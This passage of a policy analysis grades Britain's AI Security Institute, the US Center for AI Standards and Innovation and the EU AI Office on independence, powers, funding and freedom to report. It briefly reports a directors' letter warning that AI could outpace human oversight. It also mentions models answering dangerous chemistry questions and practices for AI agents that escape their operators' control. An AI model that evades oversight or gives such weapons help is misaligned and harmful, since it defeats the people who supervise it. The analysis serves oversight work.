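The partnership has an innocent explanation. The people who can judge whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work are mostly in government laboratories. The UK government gave this reason for a state-run institute in its founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, because national security evaluations require "very sensitive knowledge". But a foreign government can't see whether military users also learn from the institute's tests. The nuclear rule against conflicting duties exists to remove this kind of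 doubt.

### Access by permission

The institute has no legal power to make a developer share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that only legislation could change this. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the same view in its inquiry report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop a release. It praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, or action when officials and a company disagree about safety.

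For most of its life, the institute has done well by relying on goodwill. In August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan called its access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had the same access. He would consider a law requiring testing before release if needed.

The need looked more pressing a month later. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Asked about this in parliament, Burnham did not deny the report and spoke of AI's risks and benefits in general. A Cabinet Office spokesperson did not deny it either, but said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

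Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute had apparently done nothing to cause the interruption, but Britain could not insist on its usual first look at new models.

These were American models, however, and a British certifier might not have to certify them. It would have to certify models under British control, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Google DeepMind is the obvious exception. It has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so a treaty would have to settle whether its models count as British. The institute has no statutory powers, so it has no right to examine DeepMind's models or any military and intelligence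 models.

The institute is on friendly terms with Google DeepMind and recently expanded their research agreement. Joint research is normal for a scientific body, and it probably helps the institute's staff understand the models better. But a certifier would need to be able to make decisions that damage its relationship with its own country's leading developer, and the risk of losing a research agreement could make that harder.

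### Money and staff

The best estimate of the institute's annual budget is £60 to £66 million. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint put it at about £66 million. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the American counterpart's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about £60 million. Other press figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The Bloomberg column also reported £240 million awarded in 2025, which is probably a settlement for several years, since it would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. The Indian Express reported £360 million of government backing, which may include earlier money.

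Official announcements are harder to use. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the latest Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the previous spending review. The money also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and Downing Street gave no separate figure for the institute.

Three prime ministers from two parties have now supported the institute, and its funding has grown, whatever the exact sum. No law guarantees that support or funding. The Treasury allots money to departments, and the Cabinet Office can presumably reduce the institute's share. Burnham has also added to the institute's workload by asking it to publish details of new international standards, offering its expertise to other countries, and inviting developers to use it for independent evaluations. Any of these could leave its staff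 with less time for testing.

The institute had about 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express, and Mint reported more than 100 technical staff in September. Many came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often for less money. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a British official but far below what the companies pay. Some staff describe their time there as a government "tour of duty".

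The institute's staff have a good record. They have identified dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and other countries' institutes use their testing software. The risk is that they will leave. Hogarth warned after the July reorganization that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random, and the institute's staff can find other work more easily than most civil servants.

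Staff usually leave after a tour of duty, and their most likely next employer is a developer. General rules cover British civil servants' outside interests and the jobs they take afterwards, but these rules were not written for an office whose whole staff might be hired by the four or five companies it examines. The institute's best example of good conduct is Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. Much less is publicly known about junior testers' investments and where they go when they leave.

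### Who decides what the public learns

The institute publishes a good deal. In 2026 it released research tools, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI, and a study of how far openly downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. The study found that two recent Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute has also announced agreements with its Australian counterpart and with Germany, which suggests it has working relations with foreign governments.

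The institute keeps many of its results private, often for good reasons. But no published rule sets out who may decide to withhold a result, or for how long. Mint reports that staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and that many privately worry about the safety of new models and want the government to do more. If a minister suppressed a finding, staff who knew about it would risk breaking their agreements by reporting it. The Commons committee listed poor protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identified. Japan's regulator learned of the Hamaoka fraud only because an insider reported it.

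Ministers also help present the institute's work. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced the institute's first survey of trends in advanced AI and quoted Narayan saying that the evidence would help "unlock its benefits for growth". The release also quoted Jade Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her two jobs probably help the institute's findings reach the prime minister quickly, but they also make it hard for an outsider to tell whether she is speaking for the testers or the government.

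### The Mythos evaluation, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The evaluation is a good case for finding where someone could have stopped the institute.

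Anthropic controlled the first step because it chose who received the model. If it had left Britain out, the institute would have had no legal remedy. Washington could probably have achieved the same result by asking Anthropic, as it did in September. A British minister could have told the institute not to ask for access, but it is hard to see why, since Britain had good reason to want an early look at a model that might threaten its own networks.

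Anthropic also controlled which version the testers received and how long they had it. Nothing suggests that it used this control to get a reassuring result, but the institute could not have forced it to provide a more suitable version or longer access.

Testing was the institute's strongest step. One of its exercises is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. That spring, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. A minister could have interfered with this work only by taking away staff or computers, and the testers would have noticed.

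A minister could most easily have intervened at publication. The institute was still part of the science department, and no law gave its director the final decision on what to release. A minister could have ordered a security review with no deadline, which would have sounded reasonable for a model that was good at hacking. Anthropic could have blocked publication only if the terms of access gave it that right.

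The six days suggest that nobody held the findings up for long, but nobody had a strong motive to. Anthropic had already described Mythos as dangerous, so an official finding that it was good at hacking could only support the company's decision to hold it back. A harder test would be a model that a company had called safe and was about to sell, while ministers were courting the company to open a bigger London office. The institute might well have published just as quickly in that case, but the Mythos evaluation doesn't show whether it would have. The institute also could not have stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos.

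### The directors' letter to the prime minister

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, the institute's directors gave a much more general warning, about AI companies using AI to build their next models (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham's office published the four-page letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

The directors said that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

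The business magazine Inc. Russia gave a fuller account. The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. At Anthropic, AI under human supervision did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now oversees AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check them, and mistakes could pass into the next generation of models.

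Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments risk learning late what these models can do. A certifier that depended on developers to offer their models would face the same risk. Its declaration could be accurate for every model on sale but miss a more capable one in use inside the company.

To their credit, the directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power or data might slow progress, and that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates. Britain's best-informed officials therefore had to rely on company numbers that they could not fully check.

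The letter is weaker evidence of freedom to report than it looks. Its content was uncomfortable for the companies and fitted poorly with a government plan to speed up AI adoption. But the prime minister, Burnham, wanted people to hear the directors' alarming message. He asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted it to MPs the same day while calling for an international agreement on AI at next year's G20 summit in Britain. The directors' freedom would be easier to judge if they had published a letter that he wanted to keep private.

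### Does goodwill win access?

Many people who admire the AI Security Institute think its lack of power is an advantage. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, proposed putting it at arm's length from ministers but giving it no regulatory powers, because these would threaten its status as a trusted technical adviser. The argument is that companies hand over unreleased models because the institute finds faults they would like to repair, keeps their secrets and cannot punish them. On this view, if it could fine a company or stop a release, the company's lawyers would take over from its engineers in dealing with the institute.

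Some evidence supports the voluntary approach. Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos when it gave no other foreign government access, and OpenAI gave the institute access to Astra. The institute itself wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A British law might also achieve little against American companies, since a company that disliked a demand could delay the model's release in Britain.

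But goodwill did not protect the institute in September, when the White House was the obstacle. A law might not have prevented the interruption either, though it would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse Washington's request. The Mint column objects more fundamentally that monitoring a dangerous technology has little point if you can't stop anyone from building it.

The defenders are probably right about testing, but their argument does not apply to certification. Today a developer that shares a model risks a private list of faults and some embarrassing publicity. Under an agreement on weapons help, sharing a model might lead the developer's own country to report a breach to rival governments, and the developer might then have to withdraw the model. Developers would be least willing to cooperate with a certifier when it most needed them to, so the past three years are weak evidence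 of whether they would.

### The grades

| Test | In law | In practice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from promotion | Not met | Not met | Part of the Cabinet Office, which also runs AI strategy and adoption; ministers changed its name, remit and department |
| Legal powers | Not met | Not met | No power to demand or stop a model; access interrupted in September 2026 |
| Resources | Not met | Met | No statutory funding; about £60–66 million a year, with support from three prime ministers |
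| Competence | Partly met | Met | Special pay and recruitment but no legal guarantee; finds faults that developers have to repair |
| Freedom of decision | Not met | Partly met | No rule against ministerial instructions; critical findings on every leading model tested |
| Freedom to report | Not met | Partly met | No right to publish; Mythos findings out in six days, but many results stay private |
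| No conflicting duties | Partly met | Not shown | Remit limited to risks, but only by ministers' word; extent of defence work unclear |
| No staff interests | Partly met | Not shown | General civil service rules; the chair sold his Anthropic stake, but little is known about others |

The harshest grade is probably the one for separation in practice. The test is whether promoters can direct the institute, and ministers have done so openly by renaming it, narrowing its work and moving it into a department charged with spreading AI. A more generous grader could say "not shown", because there is no evidence that a minister or an official responsible for growth has ever softened one of its findings. A grader could also raise legal powers in practice to "partly met", because the institute usually gets the models it wants. The table counts September as a failure because that access is voluntary.

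On paper the institute does worse than NISA, which at least had a statute, inspection powers and a minister legally required to put safety first. It does better in practice, since it looks for problems and finds them, and has publicly contradicted the idea that any leading model is safe. But NISA's favourable review in 2007 suggests that foreign observers can conclude little from a good reputation.

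The grades also don't reflect that almost everything the institute is known for concerns foreign companies. It has been willing to embarrass American developers, but British ministers have had little reason to mind. A certifier would have to be just as willing to report on a model that Google DeepMind built in London or one that GCHQ was using, and to tell foreign governments that Britain had broken its commitments, and nobody has yet asked the institute to do anything like that.

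## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation against the eight tests

Most of the developers that Britain's institute has tested are American. If the United States joined a ban on AI help with weapons, its own certifier would have to examine OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI while the government was trying to keep them ahead of China. That certifier would likely be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Department of Commerce.

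### A standards office in a business ministry

The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name. Robertson reported in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* that the renamed center was to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards.

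The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September, told federal officials to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because the order applied to the whole executive branch, we can learn little about the center itself from this renaming. The 2025 renaming matters more because it came with a new task.

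A duty to make American standards dominant conflicts with certifying compliance, because an office with that duty would be fulfilling it if the ban's definition of "serious" help suited American models. Nuclear law forbids giving a regulator a second responsibility that conflicts with regulating.

The center's parent bodies also promote AI. Commerce's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation (NIST, 2026). The center also has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI (NIST). That work is useful, but it ties the center to the government's adoption of AI.

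No statute protects the center from any of this. The House Science Committee advanced a bill on 25 June to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so it has thus far existed only because the executive branch wanted it to.

### Access, money and staff

The center gets access to models through voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out other leading companies.

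On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before release, tests of models with reduced safeguards, and work in classified settings. These are good terms for a tester, but a company that disliked a finding could stop cooperating.

The center receives $10 million a year from Congress. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. According to the article, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The British institute has about 100 people, so the American one probably has around thirty.

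Transformer writes that many people consider the center's technical talent among the strongest in Washington, and that its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found. The center may have found some that the companies did not publish. It may also have found fewer because it has a fifth or a sixth of the British institute's money.

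One recent project is directly relevant to whether AI models could help people make weapons. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, released a chemistry test called DualChem, built under a research agreement with the center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test contains 600 expert-written questions whose answers could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. The researchers wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous.

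A certifier would need tests like this one. The developers have not seen the questions, so they cannot train a model to pass. But the center relied on Scale, whose customers include the developers under test, and Meta bought a large stake in Scale in 2025. A treaty partner would ask about this conflict of interest.

### Four interventions in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, based on unnamed sources and a Commerce official, in which the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining,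 and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, states that the center's director "was hired and then fired within days". Although the removal is well established, the reason for it is not.

A government could have had a proper reason to refuse Burns. The nuclear rules call for special care with staff from regulated companies, and Burns had worked for two such companies. The usual remedy is to check for conflicts before the appointment and keep the new director out of cases involving a former employer. But nobody in the administration seems to have cited a conflict of interest. Whatever the motive, anyone who led the center afterwards knew the job could end within a week. This is strong evidence against freedom of decision, though nothing suggests Burns had made a finding anyone disliked.

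Chris Fall directed the center for three months. Commerce confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run the center temporarily. In November the center still had no permanent head.

In May the Commerce Department took down the page that announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported an error message at the address on Monday 11 May, six days after the announcement. The link later led to the center's own website. A clumsy reorganization of the website could have caused this, and testing went on, so the removal is weak evidence of interference. It still bears on freedom to report. Foreign governments cannot judge a certifier unless they know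 which companies give it models and on what terms, and the department was able to withdraw that information without explaining why.

The June order to stop publishing is the most serious of these events. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a secondary summary, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction and says the halt was to last until the government had carried out a new executive order on AI security. The administration does not seem to have published the instruction. The best official evidence of it is the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which Ted Budd, a Republican, sent to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd wrote about "reports" of the order, so his letter does not independently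 confirm it. In November, the Associated Press confirmed that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Security could justify some of this. Detailed results on how well a model hacks could help an attacker, and Budd himself supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA). But the government did not limit the halt to dangerous details, and the reports had still not resumed three months after the new testing arrangements were ready in August. The center still publishes on other subjects. In October, it worked with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices do not assess any particular company's model.

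The decisions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show that the center's findings count for little. The administration restricted the models through export controls, which Commerce administers. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to help reopen access.

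This account depends heavily on one newsletter and on earlier reporting by Politico. It is weaker evidence that the center lacks independence than the order to stop publishing, since a tester need not decide on export controls, and nobody is known to have altered the center's results. But State A's certifier, in the earlier example, would have needed its government to act on a failed test. Here the government did stop a model, then reconsidered under pressure from several sides, with little involvement from its testers.

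### Who tests now, and who decides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It assigns the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to lead work on a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention the center. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing or approval requirement.

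Choosing the NSA makes technical sense because it has far more expertise in hacking than a standards office. But it is a poor choice for a certifier because it also spies on foreign networks, and a model that hacks well would be useful to it. Three days after the order, the president told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. In the nuclear convention's terms, the decision moved from a ministry that promotes the technology to an agency that uses it.

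The classified process also covers only cyber capabilities, so the center's voluntary agreements remain important for chemical and biological weapons. Transformer reported that officials also expected the center to play a "crucial" part in the new testing standards. The size of that part is hard to establish because the administration has kept the standards secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only the companies taking part would see them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

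On 29 September the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the rest.

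The accord matters for testing mainly because it leaves outside checks to auditors that the companies hire. It appoints no government auditor and sets no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies need not publish the audit results and face no penalty for breaking their promises. So one company's auditor might pass a model that another's would fail, and no foreign government could compare the results.

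Still, the companies have since accepted dates. After a meeting with officials on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire auditors and form the internal teams by 31 December, and aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). If they keep to these dates, each developer will have an outside auditor checking its safety work, which is better than relying on the company alone, although a company can replace an auditor it finds too strict.

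The president named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as federal lead on 4 October. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Clayton heads a new Super Intelligence Force that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Crowell & Moring lists three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office. The group is to coordinate the government's effort to keep America ahead in AI and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. None of the officials named in these accounts comes from Commerce or NIST.

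Then in November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. If the report is right, the center still tests models, the NSA decides which ones deserve the government's closest attention, and White House officials decide what happens next and what the public learns.

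### The grades

| Test | In law | In practice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from promotion | Not met | Not met | Part of Commerce; staff asked to report to the White House |
| Legal powers | Not met | Not met | Voluntary agreements only; others in government restricted Mythos and Fable |
| Resources | Not met | Not met | $10 million a year plus a temporary loan |
| Competence | Not met | Partly met | Strong specialists, but around thirty staff and no permanent head |
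| Freedom of decision | Not met | Not met | Director removed within days; no rule against instructions |
| Freedom to report | Not met | Not met | Model assessments stopped in June and not resumed by November |
| No conflicting duties | Not met | Partly met | Charged with US dominance of standards, though it does test US models |
| No staff interests | Partly met | Not shown | General federal ethics rules; little public information on staff holdings or later jobs |

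The grade for freedom of decision in practice is the most open to challenge. The record shows pressure on the center but no judgement that changed because of it, so a careful grader could choose "not shown". On resources, a grader could object that thirty excellent people may be enough to test a few models well. They are probably too few to test every leading model for three kinds of weapon, and certainly too few to cover the armed forces as well.

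The British institute has no more legal protection than the American center, but ministers have mostly left it free to work and publish. The American center has already lost a director and its public reports. Unlike NISA's failings, these problems are visible to outsiders, since journalists found most of them within days.

### Should a testing office answer to elected officials?

Some people argue that the center should be close to the president because this could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. Transformer's account of Mythos gives some support to this argument, because the center had the technical knowledge but lacked influence, while the British institute benefits from having a senior officer who advises the prime minister. The IAEA also wants nuclear regulators to have direct access to the highest levels of government.

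There is also a democratic argument against making the center independent. Restricting a model can cost a company billions and set back a country's defences, and voters can remove a president but not a laboratory scientist. The administration has also openly chosen to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance defended that choice when the White House presented the accord. An office that tried to impose a stricter policy through its test results would be overruling elected leaders. On this view, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members have fixed terms, is the exception, and the center is an ordinary government office doing what its government asks.

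This is a good argument about who should decide what to do with a dangerous model, but a poor one about who should decide whether the model is dangerous. The president can lawfully let a company sell a model that helps with nerve agents, but that power does not determine whether the model helps. An informal reporting line also makes officials less accountable, because it leaves no instruction for Congress or a court to examine. Members of Congress, who are also elected, were still asking in August why the reports had stopped.

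The harm to other states is greater. Suppose the United States and China had agreed on a ban, and the center found that a new American model gave a novice serious help with a chemical weapon. Under the arrangements of November 2026, the center would send the finding to the White House, which would also be talking to the developer about its accord commitments, and could not publish it. China would eventually receive a declaration that the United States had complied, but Chinese officials would know that the center could not have told them otherwise.

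They would have another reason for doubt. The center's best-known public work includes two assessments of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Budd praised them for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for steering businesses away from "unsafe Chinese platforms". The assessments may be entirely accurate, but even the center's defenders in Congress value it partly for helping American companies compete with Chinese ones. That reputation would be awkward for a body asking China to trust its assessments of American models.

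A declaration from the center would therefore be about as credible as one from the president. It would still have some value, because governments exchange such statements in most arms agreements and suffer diplomatically if they are caught lying. A report from the center that the United States had broken the ban would be far more convincing, since nobody would suspect the White House of inventing it, but the center would need the White House's permission to send it.

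## The EU, Japan and other testing bodies against the eight tests

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and to fine companies that refuse. The British and American institutes cannot force a developer to hand over a model. But the AI Office is in a department that also promotes AI, which makes it more like Japan's old nuclear regulator than like either institute.

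### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to address the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and cyber offence among these risks. A certifier would have to check much the same things, although the Act requires companies to reduce the risks and does not forbid any particular level of help.

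If the Office suspected that a model gives serious help with a nerve agent, it would follow the procedure in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that marks the July 2026 amendments. A panel of independent scientists may alert the Office, or the Office may act without an alert. The Commission can require documents from the developer by a deadline. The Office then consults a board of member states and evaluates the model, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The developer must provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

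If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A company that withholds access or ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

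The Office used the mildest of these powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of requests to developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the world's most advanced developers.

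The AI Office has the least power over the AI that would most worry a rival government. The AI Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Office's powers of recall and withdrawal concern models on the EU market, so it would have less control over a model that a developer kept for its own use.

Before it orders a measure, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further reason to act. This is a sensible way to get a fault repaired, but under an international ban it would be another weakness, because a breach could lawfully be treated as a repair in progress, as the ministries of the imaginary State A wanted.

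### An enforcer with a duty to promote

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision, before the AI Act became law. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) puts it in the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). The Office must help enforce the AI Act. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, contribute to the EU's competitiveness and growth, and help other Commission departments use AI.

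The EU AI Office fails two of the eight tests, separation from promotion and no conflicting duties, because both it and its parent department promote AI.

The European Commission's web page on its European AI Office lists six units. One deals with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance. According to EUbusiness, the unit for excellence in AI and robotics funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme that encourages companies to develop models and build them into products. The unit for innovation and policy coordination promotes the use of AI through a network of advice centres and "AI Factories". The other two units work on AI for social good and on health.

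All six units of the AI Office answer to the same management. If the safety unit found a dangerous flaw in a model that a European company had built with GenAI4EU money, the official who received the finding would also be responsible for the programme that had funded the model. A defender could point out that the safety and promotion staff work in different units and that the promotion concerns *trustworthy* AI, which might be enough on the loose reading of the nuclear convention's "effective separation". But the US Atomic Energy Commission also put promotion and regulation under separate officials, and Congress still abolished it.

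### Who can overrule the staff

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission the powers over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office may run evaluations itself, but the Commission requests access, orders recalls and imposes fines. The Office's founding decision gives it the task of "assisting in the preparation" of such decisions. The Office's staff could therefore conclude that a model was dangerous, and the commissioners could still decide to do nothing.

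The commissioners would also have to weigh trade interests, because they run the EU's trade policy and most of the leading developers are American. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from August 2026, describes strong reactions from the Trump administration when EU digital rules hit American companies, most recently over a fine on Google in July. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told the paper that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A commissioner who wanted a trade deal could make a good case for postponing a recall.

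The AI Act sets stricter independence rules for national authorities than for the Commission. Article 70 requires each member state's authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" (European Commission, *Article 70*). Their members must also refrain from any action incompatible with their duties (ai-act-law.eu, *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*). The decision that set up the AI Office contains no such clause.

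The Commission can reasonably point to safeguards against outside pressure, but these don't protect the Office's scientists from the commissioners themselves. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions, so it is hard for the French or German government to give the Office an order. The Commission has also fined a powerful company, Google, but that shows only that it is willing to act against a foreign company.

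Some members of the European Parliament had doubts about giving the Commission more control, and in February Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*, reported resistance to a plan to concentrate supervision of AI products in the Commission's AI Office. Parliament and the member states nevertheless adopted a version of the plan in July. The Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It may also inspect these systems remotely or on site, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

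### About forty people for the most dangerous models

Counts of the Office's staff range from more than 125 to about 145, but only a minority work on the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The AI researcher Théophile Touzet gave Dagens PS an estimate of about 35, and the publication reported that the job would probably need more than 150.

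The EU's AI Office can compel any developer on the EU market, yet it has fewer than half as many people working on dangerous models as the British institute, which has no such power. Dagens PS attributes this to the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot compete with AI companies' pay. The Office was still advertising for technology specialists and lawyers in September, after its powers had taken effect (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*).

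The Office supervises copyright policies and training-data summaries as well as weapons risks, and the July amendments added more AI systems to its workload. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Dagens PS against devoting all of the Office's resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because of dramatic headlines. Her concern is reasonable for a general regulator, but a treaty partner would worry instead that a copyright dispute might take staff away from tests for biological weapons.

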